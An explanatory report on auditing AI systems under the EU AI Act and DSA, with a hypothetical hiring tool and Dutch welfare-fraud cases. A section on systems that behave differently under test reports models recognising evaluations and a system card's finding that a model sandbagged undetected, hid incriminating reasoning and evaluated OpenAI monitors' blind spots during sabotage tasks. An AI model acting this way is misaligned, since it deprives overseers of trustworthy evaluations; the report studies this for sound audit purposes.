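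For this tool, the development records may be more useful. If they show that most of the training data came from a retailer that rarely hired anyone over 50, an auditor knows to test for age bias and has a likely explanation if the tool fails.

Later papers use the labels inconsistently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" access to mean access to the logs, instructions and settings that a customer such as the supermarket chain would hold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it to mean limited access to a model's internals, which can make evaluations more accurate. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw instead of relying on the label.

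*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appears in controlled tests, even though a company's own teams have the deepest access. The software company, for example, could study its model for months without learning that recruiters open only the first 30 files.

*Frontier AI Auditing* links the confidence an audit can justify to how much access the auditors have. It describes four levels for the companies with the most advanced AI.

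| Level | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly queries, usually for a few weeks | Obvious failures of safeguards | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Some internals, documents and staff interviews, for months | Negligence and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Full access over several years | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
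| 4 | Continuous verification, including of hardware | Deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 the two highest levels were not yet feasible. The paper's rough estimate for a first-level audit is $300,000 to $600,000, far more than a supermarket is likely to spend on checking a hiring tool. The distinction between error and fraud is still useful for a cheaper audit. A consultant who spent two weeks submitting test applications can report finding no sign of discrimination in the results, but cannot rule out that the software company concealed something. Legal powers to demand more access can help auditors check for concealment.

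### Systems that behave differently under test

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is no longer safe to assume for the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising tests in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, according to Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025). Anthropic concluded that it needed more realistic test scenarios.

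Remarks of this kind are an imperfect measure of whether a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports an increase of about 30% in such remarks over Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase more to a rise in refusals and a change in their wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

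The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on its model, contains more worrying evidence. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. In tests designed to provoke evasion, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does.

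In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra was also flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often as its predecessor. The drop may well reflect a real improvement, but a model that is better at recognising tests or avoiding detection could produce the same result. OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

None of this evidence concerns hiring. The current ranking tool only turns a CV into a score, and there is no particular reason to think that it distinguishes tests from real applications. The risk would be more realistic if the company rebuilt the tool on a general-purpose model, which could recognise a test because 400 CVs that differ only in date of birth look very unlike an ordinary day's applications. If the tool treated recognised test cases differently, a larger test would not help, because using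 10,900 of them per group would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

The auditor can make the test harder to recognise by mixing altered copies of real applications into the tool's normal work. The chain would have to remove the copies before recruiters see the list, so that invented applicants do not take places from real ones.

The auditor can also compare the test with the logs. Suppose the ratio for women is 0.95 in the test but 0.82 in daily use. The difference could be due to chance if the samples are small, or the applicants in the test may differ from those in daily use. The auditor can check by rerunning applications from daily use under test conditions, several times each if the scores vary. If the same version gives the same women consistently higher scores in the test, the test result is not good evidence of how the tool treats women in daily use.

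## Who checks the evidence

Comparing test results with logs requires time, access and a reason to do it. Before the ranking tool goes on sale, only the software company has to examine the evidence about it, and the company produced that evidence itself. Independent notified bodies must examine some other AI systems before sale. Public authorities can examine the tool after it goes on sale, and private certifiers will examine it for a fee.

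### The provider's own check

For every use listed in Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*, a non-profit organisation's copy of the text, the provider must:

- verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
- examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements;
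- verify that the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

The software company then signs the declaration of conformity and registers the tool. It keeps the technical file and must show it to an authority only on request.

Annex VI does not require the person who makes these checks to be independent of the development team. The compliance check concerns the information in the file, so that person never has to run the tool. Suppose the head of testing reviews the claim about women and passes it because the reported ratio of 0.93 is above the pass mark. A statistician would have noticed that the test was too small to establish the claim, but the company can complete internal control without consulting one.

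A more careful company could have an employee who did not work on the tool check the evidence. That person could note which record shows that the tool meets each requirement, and an authority could later start from those notes.

The company has to repeat the assessment after every substantial modification. It is also the first to decide whether an update is substantial, so a company that underestimates its changes can postpone the next assessment indefinitely.

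### When a notified body has to be involved

The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments to it lead to the following division of work.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
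| All other Annex III systems, including recruitment | The provider |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

Providers of biometric systems do not yet have a real choice between internal control and assessment by a notified body. They may use internal control only if they have applied standards or common specifications that cover the requirements for the system itself, and CEN and CENELEC have not finished those standards. As they finish them, the criteria will become clearer, but more of these providers will be able to do without a notified body, so outsiders will examine fewer systems before sale.

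Similarly, a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI, as the European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026. If the product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. For these systems, the market surveillance authority is normally the data protection authority or one with comparable independence. This keeps private assessors from handling sensitive police technology, but the authority may later have to investigate a system it approved.

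### How a notified body works

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes an assessment in two parts, one of the provider's quality management and one of the system's technical documentation. In practice it would proceed roughly as follows:

1. The provider applies to a notified body and submits the documentation of its quality management system, together with the technical documentation of every AI system it covers.
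2. The body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. The provider applies for an assessment of the system it wants to sell. The body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant and necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and test data, for example through a remote connection.
4. The body can demand further evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it carries out adequate tests itself.
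5. If all other reasonable means of verifying conformity have proved insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request for access to the model, including its relevant parameters.
6. The body issues a certificate, or refuses one and explains why in detail. If the training data are at fault, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.
7. After the sale, the body assesses changes that could affect compliance and carries out periodic audits of the provider's quality management, with access to the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems.

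The main weakness of internal control is that no notified body can order or run tests. A notified body that was unconvinced by a ratio of 0.93 could insist on a larger sample before issuing a certificate. It can get access to the model only after showing that other methods have failed, and subject to trade secret law. That order is reasonable for simple cases, but it delays the method best suited to finding faults that nobody thought to test for.

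A notified body may also be unable to examine the sensitive data a provider uses to look for bias. Article 4a forbids the provider from giving "other parties" access to this data, and leaves open whether a notified body counts as one. Even if access is allowed, the provider may have had to delete the data before the assessment.

The provider chooses and pays the notified body. The provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body, which stops it from applying to two at once and keeping the more favourable result. It can still choose a body with a reputation for leniency. A common assessment method would help, and the standards committee is drafting one, prEN 18285, which VDE describes as a common framework for notified bodies' assessments.

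### Finding enough assessors

An assessor cannot become a notified body until its country has a notifying authority, which designates the assessor and informs the Commission and the other member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 member states. By 17 June, nine countries had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute.

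At least two companies have prepared to assess AI systems under the Act. In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess biometric AI systems, and DEKRA calls itself the first laboratory with an accreditation under the Act. On 24 March the British standards and testing company BSI (2026) announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent but does not designate it as a notified body, so these announcements do not establish that either company could yet issue a certificate under the Act. Another testing company, TÜV SÜD, says the procedures for designating notified bodies are still under way.

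The 2026 amendments are meant to speed this up. Where a product law provides for it, an assessor can apply once for designation under both that law and the AI Act, and undergo one combined assessment. Bodies that member states have already notified under product laws may also assess the AI in those products, if the earlier procedure covered their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 27 January 2028, 18 months after the amendments entered into force.

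According to the recitals, the bodies' power to assess AI lasts for those 18 months, but Article 43 sets only a deadline for applying. If the recital is right, the power expires six months before the AI rules for products begin to apply on 2 August 2028. It would help manufacturers that want certificates early, but those that wait would depend on new designations. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that make these designations, which could delay AI-enabled medical devices.

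The amendments also introduce 22 codes that define what each notified body may assess:

- eleven for AI covered by particular product laws;
- three for biometric systems: remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition;
- eight for technologies, including systems that process text, systems that process images and video, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as agents.

To assess cameras that search crowds for wanted people, a body would need the code for remote identification and probably the one for images and video. Requiring specific codes should prevent a laboratory that specialises in lifts from certifying a language model. There is no code for recruitment, because no hiring tool needs an outside assessment. Assessors therefore have little reason to hire people who understand discrimination in recruitment.

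The Commission itself is responsible for the outside assessment of some AI systems. Its AI Office now has sole supervision of most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment before sale, the provider applies to the Commission, which must entrust the work to a notified body. The body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task immediately if it performs badly. This weakens the provider's influence over its assessor, although the provider still pays it. The arrangement will cover few systems, mainly biometric ones, because national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products.

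### What public authorities can demand

The software company sells the ranking tool without any of this, so a market surveillance authority could be the first outsider to open its technical file. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. They can get the source code on a reasoned request if two conditions are met:

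- they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements;
- tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient.

Annex VII expressly gives notified bodies access to a model's parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 does not mention parameters. This difference matters for neural networks, because their code reveals little about their behaviour. An authority acting under Article 74 would have to argue that its general powers to investigate products include access to the parameters.

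Under their general powers in the EU's market surveillance law, authorities can carry out unannounced inspections and obtain product samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do both remotely. To test the ranking tool without giving the company a chance to prepare, an official could pose as a small employer, subscribe to the tool and submit pairs of applications that differ only in date of birth.

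Equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights can separately obtain evidence under Article 77. If the 58-year-old applicant complains to the national equality body, that body can request any existing AI Act documentation it needs for its work, in accessible language and a machine-readable format. Since the 2026 amendments, it sends this request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the software company or the supermarket chain if necessary. If the documents are not enough to determine whether someone broke the law, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a test of the tool.

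Sending requests through another authority spares companies answering several officials about the same file, but it makes the equality body dependent on an office that may have other priorities. The authority must act "without undue delay", but it has no fixed deadline, and some of the logs may be deleted within weeks. The equality body keeps any powers it has under other laws to question companies directly, and using them makes sense in urgent cases.

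Bodies that protect fundamental rights may also learn of a problem without a complaint. According to *Chapter IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules, the market surveillance authority must inform these bodies if a provider reports a serious incident that breaches laws protecting fundamental rights. But the provider has to notice the problem first, and unfair scores do not cause a crash or an error message.

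### The AI Office and general-purpose models

If the ranking tool contains another company's general-purpose model, that company may hold the evidence a national authority needs. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information and still lacks it, it can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant, according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

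If the model's developer sells its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise the developer, but the supermarket chain would still answer to the national authority. In the applicant's case, the AI Office would be responsible for the scores and the national authority for what the recruiters did with them. The national authority can ask the AI Office to act against the developer, and the AI Office has up to four months to agree or explain its refusal.

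The 2026 amendments give the AI Office detailed powers over the systems it supervises. It can:

- request information, either informally or by a binding decision;
- enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms;
- order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it;
- order a company to retain data and documents;
- appoint independent experts and auditors;
- impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies that do not cooperate.

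The power to order companies to retain documents may be the AI Office's most useful one. The Office has five years to impose a fine, but companies may delete many logs after six months. An early order can preserve the logs that remain. The amendments also require the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, but they do not guarantee the money, because the requirement applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure".

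The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models themselves. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can request a model provider's documentation and, if that is insufficient, evaluate the model through a technical interface or by examining its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers began to apply in August 2026.

Before the AI Office intervenes, outside testing depends largely on the Code of Practice. Providers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under the version published in July 2025, a provider needs no external evaluator if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early enough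 and could not find anyone suitable. In the second case, the provider must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The exception for a failed search is understandable, because few organisations can test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, but it weakens the commitment most where qualified evaluators are hardest to find. The provider also selects its own evaluators. External evaluation under the Code improves on internal control because someone else runs tests, but it lacks a notified body's power to refuse a certificate.

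### Private certificates

A supermarket chain that does not want to wait for an authority can ask its supplier for a private certificate. The best known is certification to the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the organisations that issue those certificates. There are two German schemes for examining individual systems: an assessment catalogue from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS and the specification VDE SPEC 90012. Testing companies such as TÜV SÜD sell their own attestations, and the standards body ETSI has worked on what it calls continuous auditing-based conformity assessment.

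| Scheme | What it covers | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including policies, responsibilities and risks | That any particular product is accurate, fair or lawful |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The competence and methods of bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | Anything about the certified company's products |
| Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue | The risks of one AI application, the targets set for it and the measures taken | Legal compliance, since the catalogue is a method rather than a certificate |
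| VDE SPEC 90012 | Grades for one AI system on values such as transparency and fairness | That the grades are good enough, since there is no minimum |
| TÜV SÜD's Attestation of Conformity | The testing company's own judgement of an AI product | What only a notified body's certificate under the Act can establish |
| ETSI's continuous assessment | Repeated, largely automated checks of a system against measurable requirements | Anything the chosen measurements miss |

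None of these schemes gives the software company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, but they can still produce useful evidence. The Fraunhofer catalogue would require the company to set a measurable target for older applicants and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, which many buyers would not think to ask for. Continuous assessment suits software that changes every few weeks, because a certificate issued in January may describe a version no longer in use by June. But continuous assessment would not reveal that recruiters open only the first 30 files unless someone had decided to measure that.

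Buyers should read sellers' descriptions of the law with care. TÜV SÜD states in the press release on its attestation that AI products in "higher risk classes" must have a notified body verify their conformity. This is true of some biometric systems and regulated products but not of the ranking tool, so a small company could wrongly conclude that it must buy an assessment.

A certificate for a product would be more useful to the chain than one for its supplier's management. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a CEN and CENELEC technical report listed under iTeh, identifies gaps in existing schemes and considers how ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, could apply to high-risk AI. Until such certificates are common, the chain should at least check which organisation, product and version a certificate names, and which criteria the certifier used.

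### Whether self-assessment is enough

Critics of internal control object that the software company may compile a thorough technical file, sign its declaration and sell the tool for years before anyone without a stake in the result looks at the test report. Even an honest company can miss its own mistakes, as the head of testing did with the ratio of 0.93, and a dishonest one knows that a false statement will probably go unnoticed until somebody complains. Rejected applicants rarely know enough to identify the problem in a complaint.

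Defenders can reply that outside assessment is expensive and that the cost falls hardest on small companies. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, the Act requires lower fees for these companies, in proportion to their size and market, but they still have to prepare the file as well as pay the fee. A software company may also change its product many times a year, and some of those changes would need a new assessment.

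The shortage of assessors is a stronger argument, at least for now. If every system in Annex III needed a notified body in December 2027, providers of hiring tools, exam software and credit scoring would compete for the few that exist. Good products would reach the market late, and overworked assessors might approve files without reading them closely. Customers would trust such certificates, so issuing them could be worse than issuing none.

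But the rules themselves are partly responsible for the shortage, because assessors will not build up expertise in recruitment while nobody has to pay for it. Article 43 lets the Commission extend notified-body assessment, or parts of it, to the other uses in Annex III, and requires it to consider both how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. That capacity may take a long time to develop if the Commission waits for it before creating any demand.

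The last defence is that authorities can punish false claims later, which depends on how likely they are to check. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If the software company has a turnover of €5 million, it risks at most €150,000. If an authority examined one in 50 such companies each year and always imposed the maximum on those that broke the rules, the expected fine for a company breaking them would be €3,000 a year, probably less than the cost of a proper test for age discrimination. An order to withdraw the tool or the loss of the supermarket chain as a customer would harm the company far more, but both also depend on somebody finding the problem.

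Later enforcement also comes too late for many of the people affected. The chain receives 60,000 applications a year, so a fault that an authority discovers after 18 months could have affected 90,000 of them, and a fine would not give those applicants another interview.

On balance, the objection is valid for hiring tools, but requiring a full outside assessment of all of them in 2027 would be a poor remedy. Random checks would be cheaper and could start sooner. Each year, a market surveillance authority could draw a sample of recruitment systems from the EU database, request their technical files and repeat one important test for each. Every provider would then have some reason to expect the authority to read its file, whether or not anyone complained.

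Random checks would also give the Commission the evidence it needs to judge how well internal control works, since complaints reveal little about files that nobody has questioned. Internal control could stay as it is if most files supported the companies' claims. If many did not, the Commission could require notified bodies to check part of the file, ideally starting with the test results for different groups of applicants.

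## What audits in Europe have found, and whether they justify trust

Nobody has yet audited a system under the AI Act's high-risk rules, because those rules start to apply only in December 2027. But public audit offices, researchers, journalists and accounting firms have examined automated systems in Europe under other rules for several years. Many of the best-documented cases are from the Netherlands, where algorithms have had unusually close scrutiny since a 2019 scandal over childcare benefits. Officials there had used a machine learning model to help choose which parents to investigate.

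### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The most systematic review is *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public audit office. The government had no basic requirements for algorithms that could serve as audit criteria, so the Court wrote its own in 2021 after consulting many government organisations. Its framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical principles built into all four. The auditors answered every question in the framework for each algorithm and scored the answers.

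| Organisation | What the algorithm did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helped decide who was medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matched traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Alerted municipalities to welfare payments worth checking | Met all requirements |
| Enterprise agency | Assessed the risk in applications for Covid support | Weak IT controls |
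| Benefits department of the tax authority | Helped assess applications for housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helped assess applications for state pensions | Weak IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searched for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No agreement with its supplier on who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Checked the quality of passport photos | No such agreement either, and no way to verify the software's judgements |
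| Police | Predicted where and when incidents were likely | No check for bias |

Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply legal rules, and some might not count as AI under the AI Act. Four of these seven still failed, as did the two complex ones (the photo software and the police's prediction model).

Six of the nine organisations did not know which employees had access to the algorithm and its data. This was the most common fault, and it had little to do with AI. Even if such an organisation's algorithm did well in a test, an auditor cannot rule out that somebody has changed it since.

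Buyers of AI can learn the most from the photo software case. The identity data office relied on an outside supplier and could not independently check whether the software judged photos correctly. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination.

The full Dutch version of the audit, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), explains that the auditors deliberately chose algorithms with large effects on people and a high risk of misuse, so six failures out of nine is not an estimate for the Dutch government as a whole. The three passes show that a public body can meet such criteria with an algorithm that affects thousands of people.

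The audit had mixed consequences. The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because they seemed to be at odds with the minister's intentions (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police have since discontinued the crime-prediction system covered by the audit, according to NL Times, though it is unclear how much the audit influenced that decision. In 2023 they also withdrew a different tool, which predicted who would become violent, and promised to review the quality of all their algorithms (NL Times, 2023).

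The Court returned to the subject in October 2024 with a survey of AI across the national government. It counted 433 systems that the government was using or had tested, 120 of them in regular use, as Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports. Organisations had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% appeared in the official register of algorithms. The unassessed systems may work well, but their owners have no risk assessment to offer as evidence.

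In 2026, inspectors found that the Dutch probation service had been using the wrong formulas since 2018 in OxRec, one of its algorithms for estimating the risk of reoffending. The service had swapped the formula for suspects with the one for people with convictions, according to Dutch News (2026). A test on a few cases with known answers would probably have revealed the swap in 2018. OxRec also left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. The service uses algorithms to estimate this risk in about 44,000 cases a year, and judges rely on its reports when they decide on sentences and early release.

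Rules alone do not ensure that algorithms are used responsibly. Utrecht has its own rules for this, but the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Utrecht, found that staff do not always follow them (*Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport 'Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes'*, 2025). As a result, it is not always clear whether the city does enough to reduce the risks.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

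From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated, on average, the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Investigators visited some of them at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes.

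Accenture, the consultancy that helped build Rotterdam's fraud prediction model, had written that fraud prediction would bring "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to the Pulitzer Center. In 2021, government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data could lead to biased results. The city then paused the model, according to a WIRED article on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund. That year, Rotterdam's own audit office published a very critical report on the city's algorithms, *gekleurde technologie*, and the city accepted all its recommendations.

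The most detailed examination came from journalists in 2023. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes nearly two years of requests and negotiations, after which the city gave them the source code, its own evaluations of the model and finally the trained model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead. The journalists found that the file with the charts also contained the data, without names or addresses. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident and asked them to delete it, but they decided to keep it until publication, citing the exemptions for journalism in data protection law.

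With the model and the data, they could repeat the age test on the 58-year-old's job application for thousands of people at once. For gender, they made two copies of the dataset, turned everyone in one copy into a man and everyone in the other into a woman, and compared the scores. Everything else about each person stayed the same. They counted the top tenth of scores as high-risk, as the city had done in its own evaluation, and found the following:

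- People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk as people with good Dutch.
- Women were 1.25 times as likely to be high-risk as men.
- A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be high-risk as a single Dutch man.

Changing one detail at a time also kept the journalists from overestimating the effect of having children. In the original data, parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists changed only whether someone had a child, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

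Some of the model's weaknesses came from its training data. Age influenced the scores more than anything else, but the data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of that size would have contained about 880. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If the two figures are comparable, about 32% of the people the model selected would have broken a rule, and the other 68% would have been investigated despite having broken none. An outside expert called this "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh, but a model with this error rate is a poor basis for searching someone's home.

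The journalists could not find out whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, because the city did not give them the results of past investigations. This is a serious gap because a higher score for one group is not necessarily an error if members of that group break the rules more often. Even those results might not have settled the question, since investigators find more fraud where they look harder.

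Rotterdam's code included a script to test whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's variables four times before giving up on it. The city was working on a replacement in 2023 but declined to share the details. The audit office later examined Rotterdam's algorithms again and was much less critical than in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

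### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model was meant to flag welfare applications that deserved a closer look, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find more errors. The model was of a type that people can interpret, and it used only 15 pieces of information, none of which directly recorded gender or ethnic background. When journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately, according to their 2025 article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports).

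The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants, and had experts review the applications it flagged. The model was biased against people without Dutch citizenship by most measures, but not all.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
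| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict because, going by these figures, about 47% of applications from Dutch applicants deserved investigation, compared with about 60% of the others. If a model wrongly flags the same share of each group, blameless people run a higher risk of being flagged in the group with a smaller share of blameless people. No model can make all four measures equal for groups like these unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

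An auditor therefore cannot establish that such a model is "fair" without a criterion that specifies the measure. Amsterdam chose the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. To correct the bias, the city changed how much weight different people's records had in training. In tests, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

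The city then used the revised model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding problems than the city's caseworkers had been. Amsterdam shelved it in late November.

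Lighthouse Reports could examine all this without seeing anyone's personal data. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and returned only totals for each group. This is a promising method for audits that privacy law would otherwise prevent, but it requires some trust. The city could have sent false numbers, though the journalists found no sign that it had.

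They did find that the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets, and that some figures for the revised model differed from the city's published report. The overall findings stayed the same. Still, if a team this careful can lose track of which records it used for testing, less careful teams probably do so often.

Amsterdam's openness and testing allowed the city to find the problem within months and stop, but they did not produce a fair model.

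### Audits of the largest online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the Act. The audits cover whole services, but much of what auditors examine involves AI, including automated content moderation and the recommender systems that choose what users see.

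The accounting firm KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, compared the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors reach a separate conclusion on each obligation.

| Conclusion on an obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Of the 23 services with a published report in 2025, 19 received a negative overall opinion, usually because they had failed at least one obligation. The hardest obligation to meet was telling people promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how they could challenge the decision; auditors found 43% of the services non-compliant. Two services that should have had an audit, the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

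The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but the figures for each year add up to 100%, so they leave out every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. A platform can therefore improve the statistics without improving its conduct, as the social network X illustrates.

The DSA requires platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to public health. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that in the first round of audits, most auditors only checked whether a platform had a documented procedure for this. FTI Consulting, which audited X, went further and found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected these risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but did not produce it.

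X refused to implement the recommendations on systemic risks and replaced FTI with another firm, BDO. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on an obligation the Commission is investigating. The Commission was investigating X, so BDO reached no conclusion on those obligations. The negative findings disappeared from X's next audit, although X had not corrected the problems behind them.

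Auditors withhold conclusions on obligations where the Commission already suspects a breach, so the public gets no independent opinion on them. The industry group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. That is a weak reason, because auditors rarely see everything and can always state what they based their conclusion on. Albert suspects the firms also worry about liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

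In the first round of audits, KPMG, the auditor of the Chinese online marketplace AliExpress, withheld a conclusion on systemic risks because of an investigation. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, the largest fine so far under the DSA, for failing to deal adequately with unsafe and counterfeit products (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The Commission found that the company had underestimated the number of illegal products by relying on a single metric, which reflected only part of its moderation (Ernicke, *Digital Services Act*). An auditor willing to reach a conclusion could have examined what that metric left out.

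Companies were still publishing the latest round of reports on 1 December 2026, so there are no totals to compare with the year before. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. These give auditors a clearer criterion than the general wording of the law. FTI, for example, rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to check all visitors' ages, and FTI rejected its argument that checks would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy.

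The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). If ChatGPT follows the timetable of earlier additions, its first audit report will come out in 2027, and auditors will have to assess the systemic risks of a general-purpose AI system.

### What auditors could not check, and what only tests revealed

Nissewaard, a Dutch municipality near Rotterdam, used a supplier's algorithm to look for welfare fraud. The research institute TNO examined the algorithm and found it hard to check whether the supplier had met the requirements on matters such as transparency. It also found that the algorithm gave different results for the same input. Nissewaard stopped using it, according to answers to parliamentary questions published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

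| Case | What was missing | What remained unknown | What testing revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissewaard | Evidence of how the supplier worked | Whether the supplier had met the requirements | The same input gave different results |
| Rotterdam | Results of past investigations | Whether the model was wrong more often about some groups | Poor Dutch more than doubled the chance of a high-risk score |
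| Amsterdam | A reproducible record of how the city divided its data | Why some figures no longer matched | The bias reversed in real use |
| Passport photos | Any means of checking the supplier's software | Whether it judged photos correctly | Nothing, because the agency could not verify the results |
| X | The assessment that X said it had made | Whether X had assessed the risks from its use of data | Nothing, because the dispute concerned a document |

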